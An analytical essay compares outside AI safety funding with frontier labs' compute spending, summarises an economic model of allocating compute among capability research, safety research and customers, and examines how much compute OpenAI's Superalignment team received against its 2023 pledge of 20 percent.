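# Whether safety teams inside frontier AI labs share in the labs' compute, and what that does to comparisons of safety and capabilities funding

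## The comparison between safety funding and capabilities spending

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier labs include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. They depend on compute, the computing capacity of AI chips, which analysts measure in chip-hours, operations or money. Labs use part of their compute to serve customers and the rest, called research compute, for experiments, training and other development work.

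Capabilities research is meant to make models more able, and safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Some safety researchers work outside the labs, at universities, nonprofits and public institutes, and are funded by grants or government budgets. Others belong to embedded safety teams, which are employed by a frontier lab and run their experiments on the lab's own chips.

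People who argue that society neglects AI safety often cite the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending. They usually measure capabilities spending by the budgets of the largest labs or the whole industry's investment in data centres, and safety spending by adding up grants and public money.

The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* is fairly typical. It puts global safety research at $250–400 million and quotes a ratio of 10,000 to 1. These figures are inconsistent, because 10,000 times $250 million is $2.5 trillion, whereas Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the whole industry's capital spending on AI at a little under $1 trillion a year. The wiki's table also has a row for safety teams inside corporate labs, but it lists the amount as "Undisclosed".

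### Money for outside safety research

Most of the outside money is philanthropic, and more than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

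These are commitments, and some cover more than one year. The 2026 grants include $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Grantees will therefore spend well under $1 billion of this money in 2026.

The broadest tally of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grants platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

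| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Also covers biological and cyber resilience |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advises donors; has since taken down its 2026 target |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit across all its causes |
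| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Much of it for governance and building up the field |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Includes some work outside AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Pools money from several donors, some of whom also give through other rows |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Some pass on grants from larger ones |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Both totals are imprecise, mostly in ways that make them too high as measures of safety research. They include policy work, training programmes and events as well as research. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds a smaller grantmaker that then makes its own grants, though Manifund does not expect this to change the overall picture much. Some goes to causes other than AI; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million as going to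 AI. But the table also leaves out several small funders and a promise by the chipmaker Nvidia of compute "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Public money adds less. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is one of the larger programmes. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million. This would triple the institute's planned annual budget if spent in a single year, or raise it by half if spread over four. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the 2025/26 budget was worth about $89 million.

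Other public programmes can be far smaller than these. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR put $1 million into four alignment projects, each of which gets up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). AI Forge, a joint programme of two US research agencies, offers university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

Adding the UK institute's planned budget to Manifund's totals gives roughly $650 million for 2025 and a little over $1.9 billion for 2026, not counting any of the new £120 million. I would not rely much on the second digit of either figure.

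Some of this outside money comes from the labs or depends on their success. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, the UK-led research fund of over £27 million that CIFAR joined. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that much of the wealth of major donors such as Moskovitz depends on AI, so that a crash in the labs' valuations could shrink safety funding too.

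### What the labs spend on compute

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats this as a commitment and puts it at roughly triple the 2025 budget. For earlier years, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) collects press reports of what OpenAI and Anthropic paid for cloud computing. Anthropic disclosed its spending for the first half of 2026 in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

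| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8bn | $16.3bn | about $50bn (planned, full year) |
| Anthropic | $2.5bn | $6.8bn | $8.9bn (first half only) |

All of these figures include the cost of serving customers, which is a large part of the total. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 about half of its compute went to research and development and half to running its products. For the same year, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The first number is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training models. Epoch inferred the second from Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40 percent, which implies that serving customers cost the remaining 60 percent of its $4.5 billion in revenue.

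The final run that produces a named model takes up only a minority of the research half. Much of the rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the company never releases, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. An embedded safety team's experiments would fall somewhere among these smaller jobs.

The table also has no salaries, and no dollar figures for the three labs that sit inside larger companies. Epoch AI estimates all five labs' physical capacity, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it on paper. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a little under half of the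 total, so a ratio that uses only their spending misses about half of the frontier labs' compute. The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's capacity could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

Larger spending figures give more striking ratios but can make the comparison less accurate. Annual capital spending of about a trillion dollars is a poor measure of capabilities research because the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for other companies' models and for systems such as social media recommendations. The total value of a lab's contracts is a poor match for one year of grants because the two cover different lengths of time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,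 put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about 45 times the company's annualized spending in the first half of 2026.

The ratio of capabilities spending to safety funding depends heavily on which spending figure is used. Dividing the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 by about $1.9 billion of outside safety funding gives about 26 to 1. The ratio was about 25 to 1 in 2025 and has barely changed because both figures have roughly tripled. Counting only OpenAI's research compute, which is half the total if the 2025 split still holds, lowers the 2026 ratio to about 13 to 1. Using the whole industry's capital spending instead raises it above 500 to 1.

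### What the ratio leaves out

None of these versions accounts for embedded safety teams. The chips those teams use are missing from the safety side, because no grant or public budget pays for them, but they are probably counted on the capabilities side. Epoch AI's capacity estimates cover all the compute the labs use for research, training and inference. Its breakdown of company spending has categories for research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but none for safety. So if OpenAI bought extra capacity to give its safety researchers more chips, the usual ratio would go up, as if the company had spent the money on capabilities.

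The mistake has little effect on the figure for capabilities spending but may have a large effect on the figure for safety funding. Suppose again that half of OpenAI's $50 billion goes to research. One percent of that half is $250 million. Moving just that one percent at one lab from capabilities to safety would lower capabilities spending by half a percent and raise the total for outside safety funding by about an eighth.

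How much the objection matters to the comparison depends on facts about the labs that public budgets don't include. One is how much compute the labs have, especially for research. A five percent share for safety would be worth $1.25 billion if the total were $25 billion, but $50 million if it were $1 billion.

Another question is what fraction of the compute pool goes to safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The safety share is the fraction of research compute that goes to safety research, excluding compute used for customers. In practice, these categories are harder to separate. A lab might count as safety research the classifiers that run alongside its products to detect and block misuse, or work that makes a model both safer and more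 useful. Either choice could change the share substantially, even if the lab used its compute in the same way.

Besides compute, safety researchers inside a lab may also get unreleased models, internal tools, and help from the engineers who built the system they are studying. Outside groups cannot always buy these at any price, and even a complete account of compute would miss them. It would also miss the in-kind help that some outside groups get, such as the compute Nvidia has promised.

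Someone also has to decide what a lab's safety team studies, whether it may publish, and whether the lab acts on its findings. A university group with a grant usually makes the first two decisions itself. If managers make them for the lab's team, a dollar of compute inside the lab doesn't buy the same thing as a dollar of grant money outside it, and adding the two together would overstate what safety research has gained.

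### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of embedded teams often run together three claims:

- Embedded safety teams have more compute than outside ones.
- Embedded safety teams get a fair share of their own lab's compute.
- The compute that embedded safety teams use makes their lab safer.

Each can be true while the others are false.

The comparison with outside groups is about absolute amounts, and a very small share of a very large pool can easily exceed what they have. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and it has to cover salaries as well as chips. On the assumption above, one percent of OpenAI's research compute would be worth more than that in a single year. A safety team with that share would have far more compute than most outside groups could get, even though 99 percent of the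 research pool would still go to other things. Conversely, a small lab could give a fifth of its chips to safety and leave its safety researchers with less compute than a well-funded nonprofit has.

Judging whether a safety team's share of compute is fair requires a standard as well as a measurement, and there is no agreed standard. The share could be proportional to the team's headcount or to the danger of the models, or it could be a fixed minimum, as in an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan discusses. Gan instead looks for the allocation that most reduces the risk of catastrophe, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can wait. A lab might meet one of these standards and fail another with the same allocation. Knowing that the team has more chips than a university does not show whether the lab meets any of them.

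The claim that safety compute reduces risk is the hardest to establish, and it is easy to assume without noticing. In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that lowers later risk. If the probability of a catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results follow from the model's assumption that safety compute reduces risk, so they cannot be evidence for it. They indicate how much safety compute might reduce risk if the assumption is right.

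In an actual lab, the safety team's compute might not make the lab safer. The team might work on problems that have little bearing on the next model. It might find a serious flaw, and the company might release the model anyway. Its methods might make models more useful and so speed up the development it was meant to make safer. But a test that uses almost none of a lab's chips makes the lab safer if it leads the lab to hold back a dangerous model.

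## How a lab divides one pool of chips

A lab divides its chips among serving customers (inference), experiments, final training runs and safety research. Whatever a safety team gets is compute the lab could have used for something else.

### Experiments and final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated how small a part of research compute goes to final training runs at three companies.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Spent on final training runs |
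|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs by converting the number of operations used for each released model into chip-hours, assuming realistic efficiency, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Some of the inputs are rough. One MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of that company's training total, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. The OpenAI figure is the only one from a frontier lab, and it is two years old.

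A large experiment budget could favour safety teams because much of their work resembles the other experiments it covers. A safety researcher might train a small model with a deliberate flaw, adjust a larger one, or run a finished model thousands of times and study the answers. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A final training run uses a large block of chips for a long time, and lending some of them out would slow it. Experiments vary in size and finish at different times, so the lab often has to decide who gets the next free chips.

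About $4.5 billion of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs, and even one percent of that is $45 million. If final runs had used that $4.5 billion instead, one percent of the remainder would have been $5 million. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Small safety jobs might fit into some of those gaps with little effect on other work.

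Capability researchers want the same chips as safety teams, because they find improvements by running experiments. A flexible compute budget is also easy to cut. A lab in a hurry loses less by canceling next week's safety experiment than by interrupting a half-finished training run.

### One pool, mostly bought in advance

In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can replace another. Gan, who quotes the passage, reports that the company divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. It plans and assesses compute in total rather than for each workload.

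A safety team in a lab that pools its chips doesn't need chips of its own. Managers can give it more compute without buying anything, and can take the compute back just as easily. Pooling also makes the safety share hard to see from outside, because a company that plans in totals doesn't need to track safety use separately. Anthropic has started to address this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three things to measure for the public.

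The filing also states that demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply. So a chip-hour used for safety costs the company money, probably more than the average price it pays. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If the safety team had used less compute, the company could perhaps have rented less at the higher price.

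A lab buys most of the pool well ahead. As of the first amendment to the filing, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The company also plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Its customers, however, can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch as a threat to its margins. If demand fell, Anthropic would have spare chips that it still had to pay for. Safety researchers could use some of them, though a company short of revenue might prefer to use them for its next product.

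Anthropic also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Gan gives the example of compute built for training after the training has ended. The pool may therefore be harder to shift between uses over several years than from week to week. Safety research is probably less exposed to this problem than other uses, because it involves both training and running models.

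The division of the pool can change quickly. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Gan calculates from the accounts in Anthropic's filing that compute for paying customers was at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent of spending in that half-year, or about $6.5 billion, therefore went to other uses.

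The 73 percent includes research, some of it on safety, but it also covers free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) more or less describes all of this spending as research.

### A constant share of a growing pool

Gan's model starts from a simple constraint:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of the lab's compute that goes to capability research, s is the share for safety research, and i is the share for inference, which serves customers. Gan assumes starting values of 50, 5 and 45 percent, which are roughly in line with what labs have disclosed. Excluding inference, safety gets 5/55, or about 9 percent, of research compute.

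In the model, total compute doubles every six months. A lab that starts with 100 units and never changes its shares would divide them like this:

| Month | Total | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Capability minus safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 180 |
| 18 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 360 | 360 |

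So safety research's compute grows with the lab's, doubling every six months without anyone having to argue for a larger share. Capability research still gets ten times as much, so the absolute gap also doubles every six months.

This growth rate has a precedent. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute doubled twice in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A constant 5 percent share of that spending would have grown from about $70 million to $278 million a quarter. Gan calls this a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs and because spending is not the same as physical compute.

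The result depends on the lab promising a share of its pool. A fixed amount, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, does not grow with later purchases. In the example, a safety team that kept five units throughout would have 0.6 percent of the pool by month 18.

Whether the widening gap matters depends on how much compute safety experiments need. If they can run on small models, a safety team with twice the compute can run twice as many, however much the capability teams have. If they have to run on the newest model, and that model takes twice as much compute to train and run as the last one, a safety team with twice the compute can run only about as many experiments as before.

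### How compute turns into capability and safety

The model covers a period of very rapid progress. It begins when AI can take over a lab's coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. Gan takes this scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the whole period lasts 18 months if nobody slows down. During it, capability advances at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The symbols mean the following:

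- F is the capability of the lab's best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is how fast it rises.
- K is the lab's total compute, set to 1 at the start. Multiplying it by the share x gives the amount of compute in capability research.
- ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan uses one half, so four times the compute doubles the pace.
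- φ(F) (phi) is how productive research is when a model of capability F helps to do it. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models speed up the work of building their successors.

Suppose the lab cuts the share of compute for capability research from 50 to 25 percent. With ε at one half, the pace at any given date and level of capability falls to about 71 percent of what it would have been. The lab finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. If its total compute weren't growing, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages than it would have had on the original schedule.

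Safety research works differently in the model because the knowledge it builds lowers the chance, at all later times, that humans permanently lose control of AI. At the starting safety share of 5 percent, each month of work lowers that later chance by about 8 percent, so halving it takes about eight months. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns from watching its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

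In the main version of the model, learning depends on the safety team's share of compute, regardless of how much compute that share amounts to. In the constant-share example, the safety team's compute grows eightfold in 18 months, but the team learns no more per month at the end than at the start. Capability research speeds up about 28 times over the same period, because more compute multiplies its pace by 2.8 and better models multiply it by ten. Gan's formula for when each level of capability arrives puts the midpoint of the capability scale at about month 15. Safety researchers therefore have about 15 months to prepare for the first half of the scale and only about three for the second half, which contains three quarters of the danger.

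This assumption may be too pessimistic. It roughly fits the case in which every safety experiment has to run on the newest and most expensive model. It also leaves out the possibility that better models speed up safety research as well as capability research, though Gan considers versions in which safety work becomes more productive as capability or total compute grows. We cannot determine which version is closer to the truth from the share of compute a lab gives to safety.

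### Where extra safety compute comes from

A lab that wants to increase its safety share must take compute from customers or capability research. Gan asks which source a regulator should prefer if no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late and customers' loss of service is also limited. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have had during the 18 months. Within that limit, taking all the extra compute from customers can raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent of the lab's compute, leaving customers with 35.2 percent.

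When a lab moves compute from customers to safety research, capability research continues at the same pace. Customers get less service while the shift lasts, and safety researchers learn more in the same amount of time.

Taking chips from capability research slows progress. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level. Under the main assumptions, the extra preparation time matters more, so a percentage point taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. However, customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs half its chips for capability research.

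The answer depends mainly on whether those chips can switch to serving customers. If they all can, the customer share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so customers lose a lot when the work finishes late. If none can, the share stays at 45 percent and customers lose much less from a delay. Gan connects these two cases to the two statements in Anthropic's filing, because a fungible pool would allow the switch and dedicated infrastructure might prevent it.

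| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, if freed chips can all serve customers | Taken from capability research, if none can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service lost per percentage point moved to safety | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Danger removed per unit of service lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Service is measured on an index, and customers would receive about 31 units over the 18 months. The lab loses less by taking chips from customers in the first case and from capability research in the second. The better source switches when customers' share of the chips after the period is about 63.5 percent.

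Other assumptions can reverse this. The larger capability research's initial share of the lab's compute, the less each percentage point taken from it slows progress. If that share is above about 64 percent, capability research is the better place to take chips from, however the freed chips are used. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of their service, each further cut also hurts them so much that slowing capability research is the better option.

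Going by its accounts, Anthropic may already be past the 64 percent mark, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. I think this is plausible but not established, because those uses include free users, internal use and safety research as well as capability research. If the first three together take more than nine points of a 73 percent total, capability research is below the mark. The 2025 figure, at least 62 percent, was just below it even with all those uses included.

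The model also describes what a regulator should want, which may differ from what a lab would do. It has a single lab with no profit motive, and it represents competition only through the 12-month limit on delays. Gan suggests that Anthropic uses some compute for research instead of selling it to customers because it values the research more than the lost revenue. Part of that value is staying ahead of rivals, so a company deciding for itself might well take extra compute for safety from what it sells to customers, or not provide it.

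### Promising a share before knowing what works

A lab or regulator might have to set the safety share before it knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tries 13 versions of the model to see how much this uncertainty matters. In some, safety work is less productive or its findings apply poorly to stronger AI systems. In others, the danger continues after the 18 months, or safety work also advances capability.

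The regulator has to choose one set of constant shares for all 13 versions. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing which version is true raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget, compared with choosing the best constant shares for the true version.

There are two reasons for this. First, the lab knows in advance what it gives up by making the promise, because moving a given share of compute to safety takes the same amount from customers and delays capability equally whether or not the safety research succeeds. Second, the best constant shares are nearly the same in all ten versions. Less productive safety research makes every option worse but hardly changes which one is best.

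If safety work also advances capability, the regulator no longer knows how much service customers will lose when chips go to safety research. Capability arrives sooner than the regulator expected and customers lose less service, so the regulator could have chosen more safety research. When all the freed chips can serve customers, this shortfall in safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Finding out in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate that increase, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. How a lab classifies dual-purpose work can therefore affect the risk of catastrophe as well as the lab's accounts.

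The small loss applies only to choosing among constant shares. A constant share is considerably worse than one that starts high and falls. When customers give up the extra compute, the best constant share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 57.7 percent. A simple schedule that gives safety about 26 percent of compute for roughly the first 12 months and 5 percent after that lowers it to 52.1 percent. More complicated schedules lower it by only about one more percentage point.

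Giving safety research compute early works better than giving it later because the resulting knowledge helps all later work. It also takes fewer chips, since a quarter of the pool at the start is far smaller than a quarter of the pool a year later. This second advantage depends partly on the assumption that learning depends on the share of the pool rather than the number of chips. If researchers learn more from larger experiments, waiting for a larger pool also has some benefit.

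No lab is currently bound to such a schedule. Six AI and chip companies made safety commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, but according to Gan, the accord does not specify how much compute must go to safety research.

### Which results depend on the assumed risks

Some of these results don't depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk. If a safety team keeps a constant share of a lab's chips, its compute doubles when the lab's pool doubles. The 73 percent figure comes from Anthropic's accounts, and the 4.1-month delay from halving capability research depends only on assumptions about compute and research speed.

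All the catastrophe percentages depend on risks that were assumed rather than measured. The 75 percent starting point comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent, a figure also based on a judgment in that example. If the danger doesn't end after 18 months, the risk is much higher. In one such version, the constant shares chosen at the main budget still leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

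The choice between taking chips from customers and taking them from capability research depends on how much safety research achieves, but not on the overall level of risk. The dividing line stays at 63.5 percent whether the starting probability is 75, 25 or 5 percent. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed, the line drops to about 38 percent, and customers become the better source even when they could never use the freed chips. At that productivity, the extra time gained by slowing capability research no longer makes up for the longer exposure to dangerous models.

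## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to safety

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new safety team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of all the compute it had secured by then, not just of its research compute, to the problem the team would work on. This was a reserved share, meaning a safety share that a lab has promised to keep or must keep by law. Within a year OpenAI had closed the team, and people who knew its work were telling reporters that it had received only a small part of the promised chips. This is the best-documented test so far of whether a safety team gets the compute its employer could provide.

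### The wording of the promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. It hoped to solve the core technical problems in that time. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and were to lead the team doing this work.

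The team's plan needed a lot of compute. The team would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it at very large scale to work on aligning stronger systems. To test its methods, the team would also deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether it could detect the worst problems.

OpenAI did not clearly promise all of this compute to the team. It mentioned the team and the 20 percent together in the opening lines of its announcement, but later assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, described the team as its main bet in basic research, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation. The most natural reading is that other teams could use some of the 20 percent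 for work on superintelligence alignment, but that ordinary product safety didn't count.

Many people understood the pledge to be larger than it was. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its readers could easily think OpenAI meant a fifth of all the compute it would have over the next four years. In 2026 the news outlet Tech Brew was still describing the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power. Leike also left out the baseline when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

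### How much compute 20 percent would have been

Even with the baseline fixed at July 2023, the amount promised could vary by a factor of four, because a fifth of the chips used for four years does four times as much computing as a fifth of one year's output spread over four years. According to one person familiar with the team, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

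Suppose that OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and that its capacity then doubled annually. The pool would supply 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the four years of the pledge, or 1,500 in all. Safety would get the following amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the pool as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
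| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the final year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. If safety keeps a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year, its share of the pool falls from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth, even though OpenAI takes no chips away from it. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown faster than in this example. If the pool tripled each year, the same 20 units would be 0.7 percent of it by the fourth year.

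If the pledge is a fixed quantity, OpenAI also gains by waiting. Supplying all 20 units would take a fifth of the pool in the first year but only a fortieth in the fourth. The delay would hurt safety research if Gan is right that early work does more good.

The type of chip matters as well. Suppose half of a lab's chips are old and half are new, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. A team with 20 percent of the chips, all of them old, would have only 10 percent of the lab's computing capacity. Old chips may also have too little memory, or be connected too slowly, for experiments on the largest models.

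In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). A billion dollars spread evenly over four years is $250 million a year. That would have been a very large safety budget in 2023, but it is about 1 percent of OpenAI's likely spending on research compute in 2026.

### What the team received

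OpenAI gave the team its compute through the same process as other research groups. Managers set each group's budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, or chips beyond the budget.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

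Under this system a lab can fail to deliver a promised share of compute without deciding to cancel it. Each quarter the safety team competes with projects that have nearer deadlines, and each flex request is a separate, fairly small decision. Every refusal can look reasonable unless someone compares the total compute the team has received with the promise.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had delayed the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

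According to the extracts in Mowshowitz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that its actual resources were 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

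This is well below what most readings of the pledge would require. The team lasted about ten months, so the first year of the table applies. Two percent of OpenAI's compute at the time would have equalled 5 percent of its July 2023 capacity only if its total compute had already grown two and a half times. The reported figures fit the last row of the table, in which OpenAI supplies most of the compute in the final year. They are strong evidence that the team did not get what most people thought OpenAI had promised, but they can't show that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which it had until July 2027 to keep.

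Even so, the team had a lot of compute compared with researchers outside OpenAI. One to two percent of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 is $68–136 million a year, or about $3–5 million for each of the team's roughly 25 members. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in all of 2024. The estimate for the team is probably too high, because it closed in May of a year when OpenAI's spending was growing quickly, and because the team had the worst chips. Even half as much would have been more than almost any university group had.

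### How much the sources could know

People on the team were well placed to know which chips they used and how often managers refused their requests, but less so to know the company's total compute. The range of 1 to 2 percent depends on that total, so it may be a rough estimate. The sources may also have counted chips without adjusting for age, in which case the team's share of computing capacity was even lower.

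The two reports may not be independent, since some of the same people could have been sources for both. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to claw back the equity of former employees who criticised it publicly, though Altman said it had never done so. The sources therefore took a risk by talking, but readers cannot check who they were or whether they had other grievances.

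Leike's account carries more weight on the shortage itself, because he led the team and used his own name. His public posts support the claim that compute was short, but the passages Kahn quotes contain no percentage. Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If accurate, this is the most damaging evidence, since Murati helped decide who got chips. It also suggests that she understood the pledge in one of its larger senses, because giving safety 5 percent of the 2023 capacity each year would hardly have been unrealistic.

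Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. On either account, the pledge gave the team little protection, because its allocation depended heavily on Sutskever's standing or because even a co-founder who sat on the board could not get the promised chips.

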